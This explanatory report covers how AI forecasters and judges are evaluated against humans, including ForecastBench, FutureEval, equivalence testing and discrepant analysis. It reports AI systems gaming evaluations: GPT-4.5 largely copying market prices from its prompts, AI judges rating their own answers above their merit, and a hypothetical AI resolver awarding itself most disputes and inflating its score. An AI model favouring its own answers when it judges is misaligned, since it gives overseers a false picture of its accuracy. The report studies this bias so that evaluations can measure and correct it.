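Entrants on ForecastBench's main leaderboard see the market price for each market question from ten days before forecasts are due, so an AI can do well by repeating what other people think. GPT-4.5 nearly copied the prices in its prompts. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and those prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the price unchanged.

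A forecaster who copies an expert will agree with that expert perfectly, but when events decide who was right, the copy scores only as well as the original forecast. ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted every market price unchanged would score about 70.9 on market questions. In August 2026 the superforecasters' score was 75.6 and Cassi's was 76.6.

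Many AIs made poor use of the price. The organisers run their own simple models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without it. The models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than guessing, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored higher by submitting the price itself as their forecast. These models have no search or other tools, so their results are weak evidence of what Cassi's system could do without the price.

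Dominus then tested all 527 entries that had enough resolved questions, including the superforecasters, against the market. With that many tests, some forecasters will look better than the market by luck, so Dominus used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After this correction, 442 entries were clearly worse than the market price and none was clearly better.

This test used the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days after the price given in the prompt, so an entry that copied the prompt's price would usually have scored slightly worse than that later price. But even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard did no better than copying it.

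Only Cassi and the superforecasters came close to beating the market. Cassi's average difficulty-adjusted score was −0.022 (95% confidence interval −0.040 to −0.006), and the superforecasters' was −0.017 (−0.035 to −0.002). Without the correction, both results would count as significant. Dominus thinks it fair to read them that way because other people had singled out these two before the analysis began. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it was already at the top of the same leaderboard, largely on the same forecasts.

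The analysis also answers part of the frozen-baseline objection. The superforecasters' published index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed, because later questions were harder and the organisers rescaled everyone's scores. Their margin over the market stayed the same. Dominus also found that correcting for how easy or hard their mix of market questions was changed their score by only 0.0006. The adjustment therefore seems to handle the change of questions fairly well, at least for market questions, but it can't show how well superforecasters would forecast today. Their market score is still based on 57 resolved questions, which together count for as much in the overall ranking as their 521 dataset questions.

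Good Judgment cites a different test as evidence that people can still see where a market is wrong. The *Financial Times* compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI, which relied heavily on market-based trackers, only matched the market. Good Judgment reports that superforecasters have beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. The cut happened, but a forecast of 100% then scores 0 and one of 90% scores 0.01, so the superforecasters gained very little from their greater confidence. The Federal Reserve makes about eight such decisions a year, which is far too few to show whether people can reliably beat the market.

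### FutureEval: a live match

Metaculus runs a contest that avoids several of these problems. In FutureEval, professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same new questions in the same season. The ten professionals can see and discuss each other's forecasts, but the bots can't see the forecasts or the discussion. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on separate questions, so a bot can't get into the team through luck in the match itself. It then combines each side's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

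The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to whatever happened. For a yes-or-no question it is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots gave an event a 60% chance, the professionals gave it 70%, and it happened, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or about −15. If it didn't happen, the bots score about +29, because they gave the actual outcome 40% and the professionals gave it 30%. A score of zero is a tie. Like the Brier score, this score rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe. When the true chance is 70%, the bots in this example lose about 2.2 points per question on average.

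Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average for every season in which Metaculus held the match:

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

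The summer interval is an estimate based on the p-value of 0.935. That p-value means the gap of 0.26 was about 0.08 standard errors, so one standard error was about 3.2.

Within a year, the bots went from losing heavily to losing by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Good Judgment's July reply had cited Metaculus's professionals as winning every contest "by a large margin", which was true of the results available then. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result in September.

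Humans did better in the individual rankings than in the team comparison. In spring, nine of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot. In summer four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. Individual rankings depend more on luck than team scores do, but the contrast makes sense because ten bots that are each a little worse than a professional can make a strong team if their mistakes differ. More bots don't always help, as the team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08. The individual rankings are therefore more relevant to someone deciding whether to replace one professional with one bot, while the team result is more relevant to an organisation that can afford to run ten good bots.

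### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

The summer p-value of 0.935 means that if the bot and professional teams were exactly equal, luck would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points 93.5% of the time. It is not the probability that the teams are equally good. The result fits equality very well, but it also fits a 5-point lead for either team.

A lead that isn't statistically significant can be mistaken for parity. In FutureEval's match in the last quarter of 2024, the professionals led by 8.9 points, which wasn't significant. They won the next two matches by about 18 and 20 points, and both leads were significant.

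A small tournament will show "no significant difference" between almost any two competent forecasters. The Metaculus Cup, an open contest for humans and AIs, has about fifty questions a season. With so few, the forecasters who say 70% and 60% in the earlier example would differ significantly only about one time in nine. When a bot from the startup Preseen finished third behind two humans in the spring 2026 Cup, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* called it a "statistical dead heat", but the Cup was too small to reliably detect anything less than a very large difference. de Neufville, who works with Preseen and so has an incentive to promote the result, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches and says that they don't establish equality.

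To claim convergence in accuracy, a researcher needs an equivalence test. In an ordinary test, the researcher assumes that the two sides are equal and looks for evidence against it, so weak data favour the claim of parity. For an equivalence test, the researcher fixes a margin before seeing the results, assumes that the two sides differ by at least that much, and looks for evidence that the gap is smaller. As in the radiologists' interchangeability test, the confidence interval for the gap has to fit within the margin, but here the gap is in accuracy and both ends of the interval (usually a 90% one) must fall within the margin. With weak data the interval is wide and the claim fails.

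If the only worry is that the AI might be worse, the researcher can check just that end of the interval. This is called a non-inferiority test.

### What margin the data would support

The p-values published for ForecastBench and FutureEval come from ordinary tests of whether the gap is zero. It's too late to set a margin in advance for those matches, but a rough calculation gives the smallest margin their results would have supported.

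For FutureEval, the 90% interval is about −4.3 to 1.8 in spring and −5.6 to 5.0 in summer. The spring results would therefore have supported equivalence within 4.3 points, and the summer results only within 5.6. The summer gap was smaller, but the results varied more, so they are weaker evidence of equivalence. Pooling the two seasons, which assumes the teams' relative strength didn't change, gives an interval of about −3.6 to 1.6 and a margin of 3.6 points.

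That margin is easier to judge as an error in a forecast. Suppose every event has a true chance of 70% and the professionals always forecast 70%. A bot team that always forecast 57% would lose to them by about 3.6 points per question. The two seasons together can rule out a bot team much worse than this, but not one that always forecasts 60%.

ForecastBench's market questions give nearly the same result. Cassi's adjusted score is better than the superforecasters' by 0.005. Combining the uncertainty in the two scores gives a 90% interval from 0.025 in Cassi's favour to 0.016 in the superforecasters' favour. The data would support equivalence with a margin of 0.025, or non-inferiority with a margin of 0.016. As before, a Brier penalty of 0.016 corresponds to saying about 57% when the true chance is 70%. The comparison probably favours the AI slightly, because Cassi is the best of many entries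 and the top entry has usually had some luck.

For comparison, superforecasters led GPT-4.5 by 0.020 overall in October 2025, enough for the benchmark's organisers to say superforecasters were still ahead. With an equivalence margin of 0.025, researchers would have judged the two equivalent if they had measured that gap precisely enough.

Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions, though not yet on conditional ones about what would follow if something else happened. For traditional questions, this summarises the best estimates well. In both contests the measured gap is close to zero, and the trend has strongly favoured the AI. But the tournament results don't yet establish that a hospital or ministry would lose almost nothing by switching from professionals to bots.

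A tighter answer mostly requires more questions. Suppose an organiser chose a margin of 2.2 FutureEval points, the score lost by saying 60% instead of 70%. If the two teams were equal and the results varied as much as they did in spring, the organiser would need about 600 questions, six times as many as in the spring match, for an 80% chance of showing that the teams were equal to within that margin. The equivalent margin on ForecastBench is 0.01. Reaching it with separate sets of questions would take about 13 times as many resolved market questions on each side, which for the superforecasters means about 750 instead of 57. The new superforecaster round could need fewer if people and AIs answered the same questions, because more of the luck would then cancel out.

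## What happens to the score when the AI helps settle disputes

Even in a forecasting tournament, someone has to look up what happened, but many of the hospital's 180 disputes have no outcome to look up. The AI has already read every case, and a second reading would cost almost nothing, so the hospital might ask it to review the disputes and decide who was right.

### The arithmetic on 1,000 decisions

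Suppose the AI and the expert are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. They are then both right on 810 of the 1,000 decisions (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong on 10 (0.1 × 0.1). Only the AI is right on 90, and only the expert is right on another 90. They therefore agree on 820 decisions and disagree on 180, as in the log.

A perfect resolver would award 90 disputes to each side. If the hospital counts all 820 shared answers as correct, the AI and the expert each score 91%. Both scores are one percentage point too high because ten of those shared answers are wrong, but the AI and the expert are in fact equally accurate.

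If the AI settles the disputes and sides with itself 80% of the time, it wins 144 of them and the expert wins 36. The AI then scores 96.4% and the expert scores 85.6%. The two are equally good judges, but their scores differ by 10.8 points, and the expert appears to make four times as many mistakes as the AI.

This can happen without any favouritism. Suppose the AI was right in 90 of 180 disputes and wrong in the other 90. On a second reading, it upholds all 90 correct answers and admits 36 of its mistakes. It has still sided with itself in 144 of the 180 disputes, and the 54 mistakes it missed both times account for the whole gap.

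The AI's lead is

*D*(2*s* − 1)

where *D* is the share of decisions in dispute and *s* is the share of disputes that the AI awards to itself. Here it is 0.18 × 0.6 = 0.108. The AI's accuracy affects this lead only by changing the number of disputes, and it does so in the wrong direction. The table keeps the expert at 90% and *s* at 80%:

| AI's real accuracy | Disputes | AI's score | Expert's score | AI's real lead | AI's measured lead |
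|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 98.0% | 92.0% | 10 points | 6.0 points |
| 90% | 180 | 96.4% | 85.6% | 0 | 10.8 points |
| 80% | 260 | 94.8% | 79.2% | −10 points | 15.6 points |

The worst of the three AIs gets the biggest lead, because it disagrees with the expert most often and wins most of the disagreements. In practice *s* would probably vary, since a more accurate AI has more answers worth upholding. But the hospital sees only how often the AI sided with itself, so it can't tell whether the AI was right or made the same mistake twice.

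Even a small role for the AI can change the result. If it settles only 45 of the 180 disputes and a neutral resolver splits the rest evenly, the AI leads by 2.7 points. The hospital had planned to accept convergence in accuracy if the gap was no more than two points, so the AI's role in settling disputes would by itself make two equally accurate judges fail the test.

It is also optimistic to assume that errors are independent. If the AI and the expert share half their errors, they are both wrong on 50 decisions and disagree on only 100. A perfect resolver then gives each of them a score of 95%, which is five points too high.

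### The argument against self-resolution

The arithmetic depends on how often the AI sides with itself. Philosophers have made a more general argument, that such verdicts are poor evidence whatever the numbers turn out to be. Applied to the hospital, it goes like this:

1. A test can show that the AI is accurate only if the AI could have done badly on it.
2. When two judges disagree, neither one's reasoning about the disputed case can show which of them is the better judge.
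3. An AI that settles its own disputes uses the same reasoning that led to its disputed answers.
4. So the disputes that the AI awards to itself are no evidence that it is more accurate than the expert.

The first premise comes from a puzzle about a fuel gauge, which Jonathan Vogel published in 2000 and Titelbaum retells in *Tell Me You Love Me*. A driver, Roxanne, relies on her gauge without ever having checked that it works. When the gauge reads full, she believes that the tank is full and concludes that the gauge was right. She does this for many days and credits the gauge with a perfect record. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. Roxanne's gauge is in fact reliable, so her conclusion is true, but her procedure is flawed because it would have given a broken gauge the same perfect record. Titelbaum calls this kind of investigation "no-lose".

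Vogel raised the puzzle as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Cohen argues in *Bootstrapping* that it affects every theory on which people can be justified in trusting a source before they have reason to think it reliable. *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* discusses a version in which someone looks at a series of coloured cards, notes that each is the colour it appears to be, and infers that their colour vision is good.

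Some philosophers defend such reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes William Alston's view that a track record of this kind can justify trust in perception. If people are entitled to believe what they see without first proving that their eyes work, they are also entitled to use those beliefs as premises. This may be the best anyone can do for perception as a whole, because nothing outside perception can be used to check it. The hospital's case is different because it wants to compare two rival judges. If the expert settled the disputes and sided with the expert's own answers 80% of the time, the scores would swap to 96.4% for the expert and 85.6% for the AI, so the same log would support opposite conclusions depending on who settled the disputes.

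Douven and Kelp (2013) make a more useful objection in *Proper bootstrapping*. They argue that rejecting all bootstrapping is unwarranted and that fairly modest restrictions are enough to exclude the bad cases. Unlike Roxanne's gauge, which could never be found wrong, the hospital's AI conceded 36 disputes. If those concessions were right, the AI made at least 36 mistakes, so its accuracy was at most 96.4%. The first premise therefore doesn't rule out self-resolution entirely. The AI's verdicts carry some information, but the hospital would be wrong to report this upper limit as an estimate of the AI's accuracy.

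The second premise comes from work on what people should do when someone equally competent disagrees with them. David Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends splitting a restaurant bill in their heads. They have been equally reliable in the past, but one makes it $43 each and the other $45. The first friend can't dismiss the other's answer on the grounds that the correct answer is $43. Each has to assess the other on grounds independent of the dispute, such as the other's record on earlier bills.

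Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, connects this to bootstrapping. Suppose two people have every reason to think they are equally good judges, and they then disagree about a long series of cases. If one of them could favour their own answer each time just because it was theirs, that person could look back and conclude that they had been right more often, and so were the better judge, without anyone checking a single answer. Elga considers this absurd, and the hospital would be asking the AI to do almost exactly the same thing.

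Christensen discusses an apparent counterexample to the premise. If the second friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, the first friend could dismiss that answer at once. But the grounds for dismissing it don't depend on either friend's calculation, because anyone at the table could see that one person's share can't exceed the total. Other philosophers hold that whoever reasoned correctly is entitled to stand by the answer. That may be true, but it doesn't help the hospital find out who reasoned correctly.

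The third premise is the weakest, because a second look can draw on new material. If the AI reads a blood test result that arrived after its first judgment, the verdict comes from the laboratory and the AI adds little. A longer analysis or a different prompt might also lead to a different answer. The premise is nearly true when the AI rereads the same file with the same instructions, but much less so when it looks up an event that has happened since. The next section covers measurements of how strongly AI judges prefer their own answers.

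### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers faced the same problem well before AI judges existed. For years, their answer key for chlamydia was cell culture, or trying to grow the bacterium from a patient's sample. Culture almost never reports an infection that isn't there, but it misses some real ones. More sensitive tests later detected some of the infections that culture had missed, and researchers who used culture as the key had to count these as false alarms.

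Researchers tried to fix this with *discrepant analysis*. They gave everyone both tests, re-examined only the samples where the new test and the answer key disagreed, and rescored the new test. In *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (1998), Alonzo and Pepe date the method to 1984 or earlier and cite its use for ten infections, including tuberculosis and hepatitis C. They trace the first published criticism to 1996.

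They show the effect with data from 324 patients at two clinics in China and Taiwan. The new test and culture disagreed on ten samples, and a third test, PCR, settled those ten. Alonzo and Pepe also tried a composite key, which counted a patient as infected if either culture or PCR was positive and ignored the new test. For this they needed PCR results on every sample that culture had called negative. *Sensitivity* is the share of infected patients that a test detects:

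| Answer key | Infected patients | Detected by the new test | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture alone | 23 | 20 | 87.0% |
| Discrepant analysis | 26 | 24 | 92.3% |
| Culture or PCR | 29 | 24 | 82.8% |

Two of the three extra infections in the last row came from the 294 samples that were negative on both culture and the new test. Nobody doing a discrepant analysis would have retested those samples. If PCR had found nine infections among the 294 instead of two, the new test's sensitivity would have dropped to 66.7%, while discrepant analysis would still have given 92.3%. The composite key can be wrong too, since it is accurate only if culture and PCR rarely give false positives.

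Rescoring only the disagreements raises the AI's score even if the resolver knows nothing. The microbiologist Alexander McAdam illustrated this with a coin toss, and the hospital's log can be used the same way. The AI scores 82% against the expert's answers. If the hospital tosses a coin for each of the 180 disputes and changes the answer key whenever the AI wins, the AI gains about 90 cases and scores 91%. A perfect resolver would have given it the same score. The tosses can only raise the score, because nobody reopens the cases where the AI and the expert agreed.

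Settling disputes by coin flip would favor neither judge, so two equal judges would tie, but a better AI would also look no better than the expert. An AI that settles its own disputes gets the same automatic boost and can also give itself a lead over the expert.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises against revising the answer key by retesting only the cases where two tests disagree. In its example, a new test and an old one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. A highly reliable third test is then used on the other nine, and it agrees with the new test on eight and the old one on one. After the researchers revise the key, the new test appears to be right on 219 of the 220 patients, or 99.5%.

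In this invented example, we know the truth about all 220. The new test was right on 212, or 96.4%. It made eight mistakes, but the old test had made seven of the same mistakes, so only one showed up as a disagreement. The new test's true sensitivity was 86.3%, but it comes out as 97.8% when scored against the revised key.

The revised figures correctly show that the old test made seven more mistakes than the new one. But they lower the old test's count from 15 to 8 and the new test's from 8 to 1. A regulator who saw only the revised figures would conclude that the new test had almost eliminated errors, when it had roughly halved them. This is why the FDA, which calls discrepant analysis "just a more complicated wrong solution", says that resolving disagreements with a reliable third test can show which test is right more often but not by how much.

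The FDA sets two conditions for an unbiased estimate of accuracy. The resolver must be a reference standard, meaning the best available way of finding out the truth, and the researchers must also check at least some of the cases on which the tests agreed. The FDA also says that repeating the new test on the disputed samples provides no useful information about its performance. Asking the AI to settle its own disputes is close to repeating the test. Collecting more cases doesn't help either, because a larger study reduces chance variation but not bias. At 10,000 decisions the hospital's AI would still lead by 10.8 points, with a narrower and more convincing confidence interval.

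Discrepant analysis is sometimes more accurate than leaving the key unchanged. Alonzo and Pepe cite a 1998 study by Green and colleagues, which found that in some situations the result is closer to the truth than the score from culture alone, but that an imperfect resolver can make the bias even larger than a perfect one would. Alonzo and Pepe are most worried about resolvers that make the same kinds of errors as the new test. An AI that reviews its own answers is an extreme case of such a resolver.

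Discrepant analysis is still used despite the criticism. A 2024 paper, *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, still lists it as a source of bias. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) follows the FDA's recommendation by reporting the retest results without changing the test's scores. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* (2026) compares a new test for respiratory viruses with an established one, runs a third test on the samples where the two disagree, and takes the majority result as correct. This is still discrepant analysis, because the third test can never change the result when the first two agree.

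In Doctronic's prescription pilot in Utah, a second physician's review similarly raised the AI's score from 91% to 97%. Nobody reported a second review of the renewals the first physician had approved, so the score could only go up.

### Incorporation bias

Discrepant analysis uses the new test to decide which cases to reopen. In some studies the new test also helps decide the answer, and the resulting error is called *incorporation bias*. Catalog of Bias, an online reference on research errors, gives the example of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer. Some studies of its accuracy used the PSA result as one criterion for deciding who had cancer. A patient with a high PSA was then more likely to count as having cancer, which made the high PSA look correct.

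The size of this bias is hard to estimate. Catalog of Bias cites a review that compared studies' odds ratios, which measure how well a test separates sick people from healthy ones. The ratios were 60% higher on average in studies that used two or more reference standards than in studies that used one. But not all the studies with multiple standards included the new test in the standard, so the 60% can't be attributed to incorporation alone.

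A resolver can also be too close to the new test without being the same test. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* (2017) examined studies of a panel that detects gut infections by PCR. Four of the studies used other PCR tests, which looked for different genetic targets, to settle disagreements between the panel and standard methods. The reviewers still didn't consider these resolvers independent and expected them to favour the panel. When the panel was positive and standard methods were negative, the resolvers did generally agree with the panel. When the panel was negative and standard methods were positive, the resolvers more often agreed with the standard methods.

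The similarity between the tests therefore didn't guarantee a win for the panel. PCR resolvers may be good at finding infections, whichever method found them first. Similarly, a second AI from the same company might share the first one's blind spots on some questions and correct it on others. The hospital can't assume that such a resolver is neutral or that its every verdict favours the first AI.

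### An AI resolver for 1,499 forecasting questions

FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, tested an AI resolver on a task where people could check its work. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 yes-or-no questions about events in late 2025, such as whether a drug would be approved by the end of December. Several models forecast the answers, and in January 2026 the researchers used AI agents to find out what had happened.

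Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one with a different prompt from the other two, searched the web and gave a verdict on each question. When the three disagreed, which happened on 131 questions (8.7%), Anthropic's Opus 4.5 gave a verdict as a tiebreaker. When two of the Gemini copies agreed against the third, Opus sided with the majority 74% of the time.

An expert forecaster then checked a random 100 questions by hand and found four errors. Two verdicts were reversed, one in each direction, and two other questions should have had no verdict because the sources their rules relied on didn't provide the data. Bosse and colleagues estimate the error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Checking by hand took an average of 13 minutes per question, so checking all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours.

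Gemini 3 Pro, which supplied most of the verdicts, also had the best forecasting score, with a Brier score of 0.134. GPT-5 scored 0.149, GPT-5 Mini 0.155, and two older Gemini models 0.165 and 0.179. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in all 10,000 of the researchers' random resamples of the data. But resampling reuses the same verdicts, so it can't detect errors in the answer key.

A few wrong verdicts could turn a tie between two forecasters into a clear win for one of them. Suppose both answer the same 100 questions, one always saying 90% and the other always saying 10%, and exactly 50 of the events happen. Each has a Brier score of 0.41. If the resolver gets 95 questions right but records a yes on the other five, where the answer was no, the first forecaster's score improves to 0.37 and the second's worsens to 0.45.

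When a resolver changes a no to a yes, the penalty for a forecast of *f* changes from *f*² to (1 − *f*)², a difference of 1 − 2*f*. The gap between two forecasters' penalties on that question therefore shifts by twice the difference between their forecasts. For forecasters who say 90% and 10%, each wrong verdict shifts the gap by 1.6, and five of them shift the average gap over 100 questions by 0.08. For forecasters who say 70% and 60%, the same five errors would shift the average gap by only 0.01, but that is still as large as the first forecaster's advantage when the true chance is 70%.

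By the same calculation, the overlap is unlikely to have created all of Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5 in FutureSearch's ranking. The lead is 0.015 per question, or about 22.5 points of penalty over 1,499 questions. The human check found two wrong yes-or-no verdicts in 100, which suggests about 30 in the whole set. For 30 wrong verdicts to create the entire lead, every one would have to favour Gemini 3 Pro, and the two models' forecasts on those questions would have to differ by about 38 percentage points on average.

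It isn't impossible, though, because the check covered only 100 questions. If the true error rate was near 9.8% and all the errors were wrong verdicts, there would be about 147 wrong verdicts. An average difference of 8 points would then be enough, provided every error favoured the same model. The expert's check can't settle this because the paper doesn't report which forecaster gained from the errors.

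The errors could favour Gemini 3 Pro if it had the same habits as a resolver and as a forecaster. Bosse and colleagues found that the resolver tended to take search snippets at face value and, on obscure questions, treated a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list under certain orders. The answer was in a database, and the Gemini agents got it wrong. A wrong "no" resolution helps whichever forecaster gave the lowest probability. If Gemini 3 Pro also tended to give low probabilities on obscure questions, its errors as a resolver would have improved its forecasting score.

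Some other results count against a strong bias of this kind. The two older Gemini models came last, though a resolver that favoured Gemini models in general should have helped them too. This is only modest evidence, because they also relied on weaker research. Gemini 3 Pro, however, had no research advantage over GPT-5, because its forecasts used the material GPT-5 had gathered.

Most of the third premise also doesn't apply to FutureSearch's design. Gemini 3 Pro forecast from research done in October, but when it resolved questions, it could search the web in January for reports of what had happened. The two tasks overlap only where reports are missing or the question's wording is unclear. The overlap is therefore very unlikely to have put Gemini 3 Pro in first place, though it could have changed the size of the lead.

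Some of the agents' disagreements also show how much one model's verdicts vary on the same question. The two Gemini copies with the same prompt gave different verdicts on 70 of the 1,499 questions, so they agreed 95% of the time. The copy with a different prompt disagreed with each of the others on 100 to 102 questions, which lowered agreement only to 93%. When all three copies made the same mistake, Opus couldn't correct it as the tiebreaker because it never saw unanimous verdicts. The Gemini copies alone would have thrown out no questions. Opus threw out five, but the expert's check suggests that the right number was about 45.

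### When the AI is right and the key is wrong

A serious argument for letting the AI dispute the answer key is that the key may be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, of a kind that typically takes a world expert up to about a day. The model's final answer was right on 49. Several of those answers were first marked wrong, then accepted after the researchers learned that the model had found errors in the human solutions. If the researchers had refused to reopen the key, they would have penalised the model for being right where the people who wrote the key were wrong.

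This will happen more often as models improve. If an AI makes very few mistakes, most of the answers that a fallible key marks wrong will be correct. An evaluator who never corrects the key will then mostly be measuring the key's errors.

But reopening only the cases that the AI appears to have got wrong creates a new bias. Suppose the hospital has a panel of specialists write an answer key for its 1,000 decisions, and the key is right 95% of the time. The AI and the expert are each right 90% of the time, and all the errors are independent. Each matches the key on 860 decisions, including 855 where the key is right and 5 where it is wrong. They both score 86%, four points below their true accuracy.

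The hospital now reopens the 140 cases on which the AI and the key differ. A perfect resolver finds that the key was wrong in 45 of them. What happens next depends on who benefits from the corrections:

| What the hospital does | AI's score | Expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original key | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Reopens the AI's 140 cases and rescores only the AI | 90.5% | 86.0% |
| Reopens the AI's 140 cases and rescores both | 90.5% | 89.6% |
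| Reopens every case on which either differs from the key and rescores both | just over 90% | just over 90% |

Reopening the AI's cases brings its own score closer to the truth, from four points too low to half a point too high. Green and colleagues likewise found that discrepant analysis can sometimes be more accurate than an uncorrected key. But reopening only the AI's cases distorts its comparison with a human expert. If only the AI can appeal, it leads an equally good expert by 4.5 points, even though every correction was right. Rescoring the expert on the corrected key removes most but not all of that lead, because the key still contains the five errors that the AI also made. These count in the AI's favour and mostly against the expert.

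These figures assume the resolver is always right. If the AI ruled on its own 140 appeals and upheld 80% of them, it would win 112 when it deserved to win only 45, and its score would be 97.2%.

The bias was probably small in the physics test because the answers were long calculations. Two people who get a long calculation wrong will usually arrive at different answers, and the mismatch gives someone a reason to check. The exception is a mistake that the model and the physicist both took from the same source, such as a faulty formula in a standard textbook. A physicist can also follow the model's derivation and find the line where the human solution went wrong, so the correction doesn't have to depend on trusting the model. The hospital's triage decisions have neither advantage. They are yes-or-no questions, so two people who are wrong always give the same answer and nobody notices. The AI's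 argument that a patient could safely have waited may also be persuasive even when it is wrong.

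## Whether AI judges favour their own side

The hospital's AI could have ruled for itself in 144 of the 180 disputes without any favouritism. *Self-preference* is an AI judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants, so measuring it requires an independent estimate of that quality.

Researchers first reported self-preference in 2023. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models better at recognising their own text tended to favour it more. Early work often counted how many times a model picked its own answer over another model's. A model that writes better answers will have a high count even if it has no bias.

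### Subtracting the real quality

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, correct for this by comparing the judge with a *gold judge*, a stand-in for the truth. Their DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is

DBG = *w*(judge) − *w*(gold)

Here *w*(judge) is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer, and *w*(gold) is the share in which the gold judge picks that same answer. A score above zero means self-preference. The hospital's AI sided with itself in 80% of disputes. If a perfect resolver would have sided with the AI in 50%, the AI's DBG score is 30 points.

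The correction can reverse a finding. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of comparisons, while Llama, judging the same answers, preferred Qwen's in 50.0%. The gold judge preferred Qwen's in 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, although comparing its judgments with Llama's alone would suggest mild self-preference.

The DBG score assumes that a judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + *b*), where δ is how much better that answer really is, *b* is the judge's bias, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The gold judge has no bias, so it picks that answer with probability σ(δ). DBG is the average of σ(δ + *b*) − σ(δ). When two answers are equally good, a bias of 1 raises the probability from 50% to 73%. When the judge's own answer is much better (δ = 3), the same bias raises it only from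 95% to 98%. A low DBG score can therefore mean that the judge was fair or that one answer was much better in most of the comparisons.

No unbiased judge was available, so Chen and colleagues let three models from other families vote: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The judges under test then compared answers to 500 everyday prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. These are the scores of five judges that all compared their own answers with Llama 3.1 70B's:

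| Judge | Type | DBG score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | ordinary | 41.7 points |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | ordinary | 2.1 points |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | ordinary | 2.6 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 32 billion | reasoning | 4.8 points |
| QwQ, 32 billion | reasoning | 0.6 points |

Model size had a large effect on the bias, while training a model to reason before answering had no consistent effect. The later stage of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, did not make the bias worse. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 25.6 points before that stage and 0.2 after it.

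The tiny Qwen model's DBG score of 41.7 may have little to do with favouritism. A judge that picks at random gives its own answers half the wins. If the gold judge gave the tiny model's answers 8% of the wins, which is plausible against an opponent 140 times its size, random picking alone would produce a score of 42.

The scores near zero are also hard to interpret. If a judge and the gold judge disagree on a fifth of 500 comparisons, chance alone typically moves the score by about 2 points. The gold judge is also an imperfect standard. On 100 comparisons that people also judged, the gold judge and the people gave one model similar shares of the wins (66% and 63%), but they picked the same answer in only 74 cases (a kappa of about 0.43). DBG can detect a judge that gives itself 30 points too many, but it can't show that a large model is free of bias.

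### How much judges differ

AI judges vary widely in how much they favour their own answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, had ten models judge their own and one another's answers, then compared the rating each gave itself with the average rating it got from the others. On a public set of hard prompts, GLM-4-Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, rated itself 90% above the others' average, while GPT-4o rated itself 38% below. On the researchers' own prompts, the range was narrower, from 21% below to 56% above. Because the comparison is only with other models' ratings, GPT-4o may have underrated itself, or the other nine may have overrated it.

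A judge's self-preference is easier to isolate when the answers it compares are equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers from 20 models to 100 questions and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score them out of 10. They treated two answers as equal if their scores were within 0.25 of each other. They also gave each judge pairs in which one answer was clearly better, and dropped any judge that got fewer than 80% right. This excludes incompetent judges, which may have inflated Chen and colleagues' results.

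Among the judges that passed, more capable models were no fairer, and by some measures less fair. Yang and colleagues call the capable but biased judges "Machiavellian judges".

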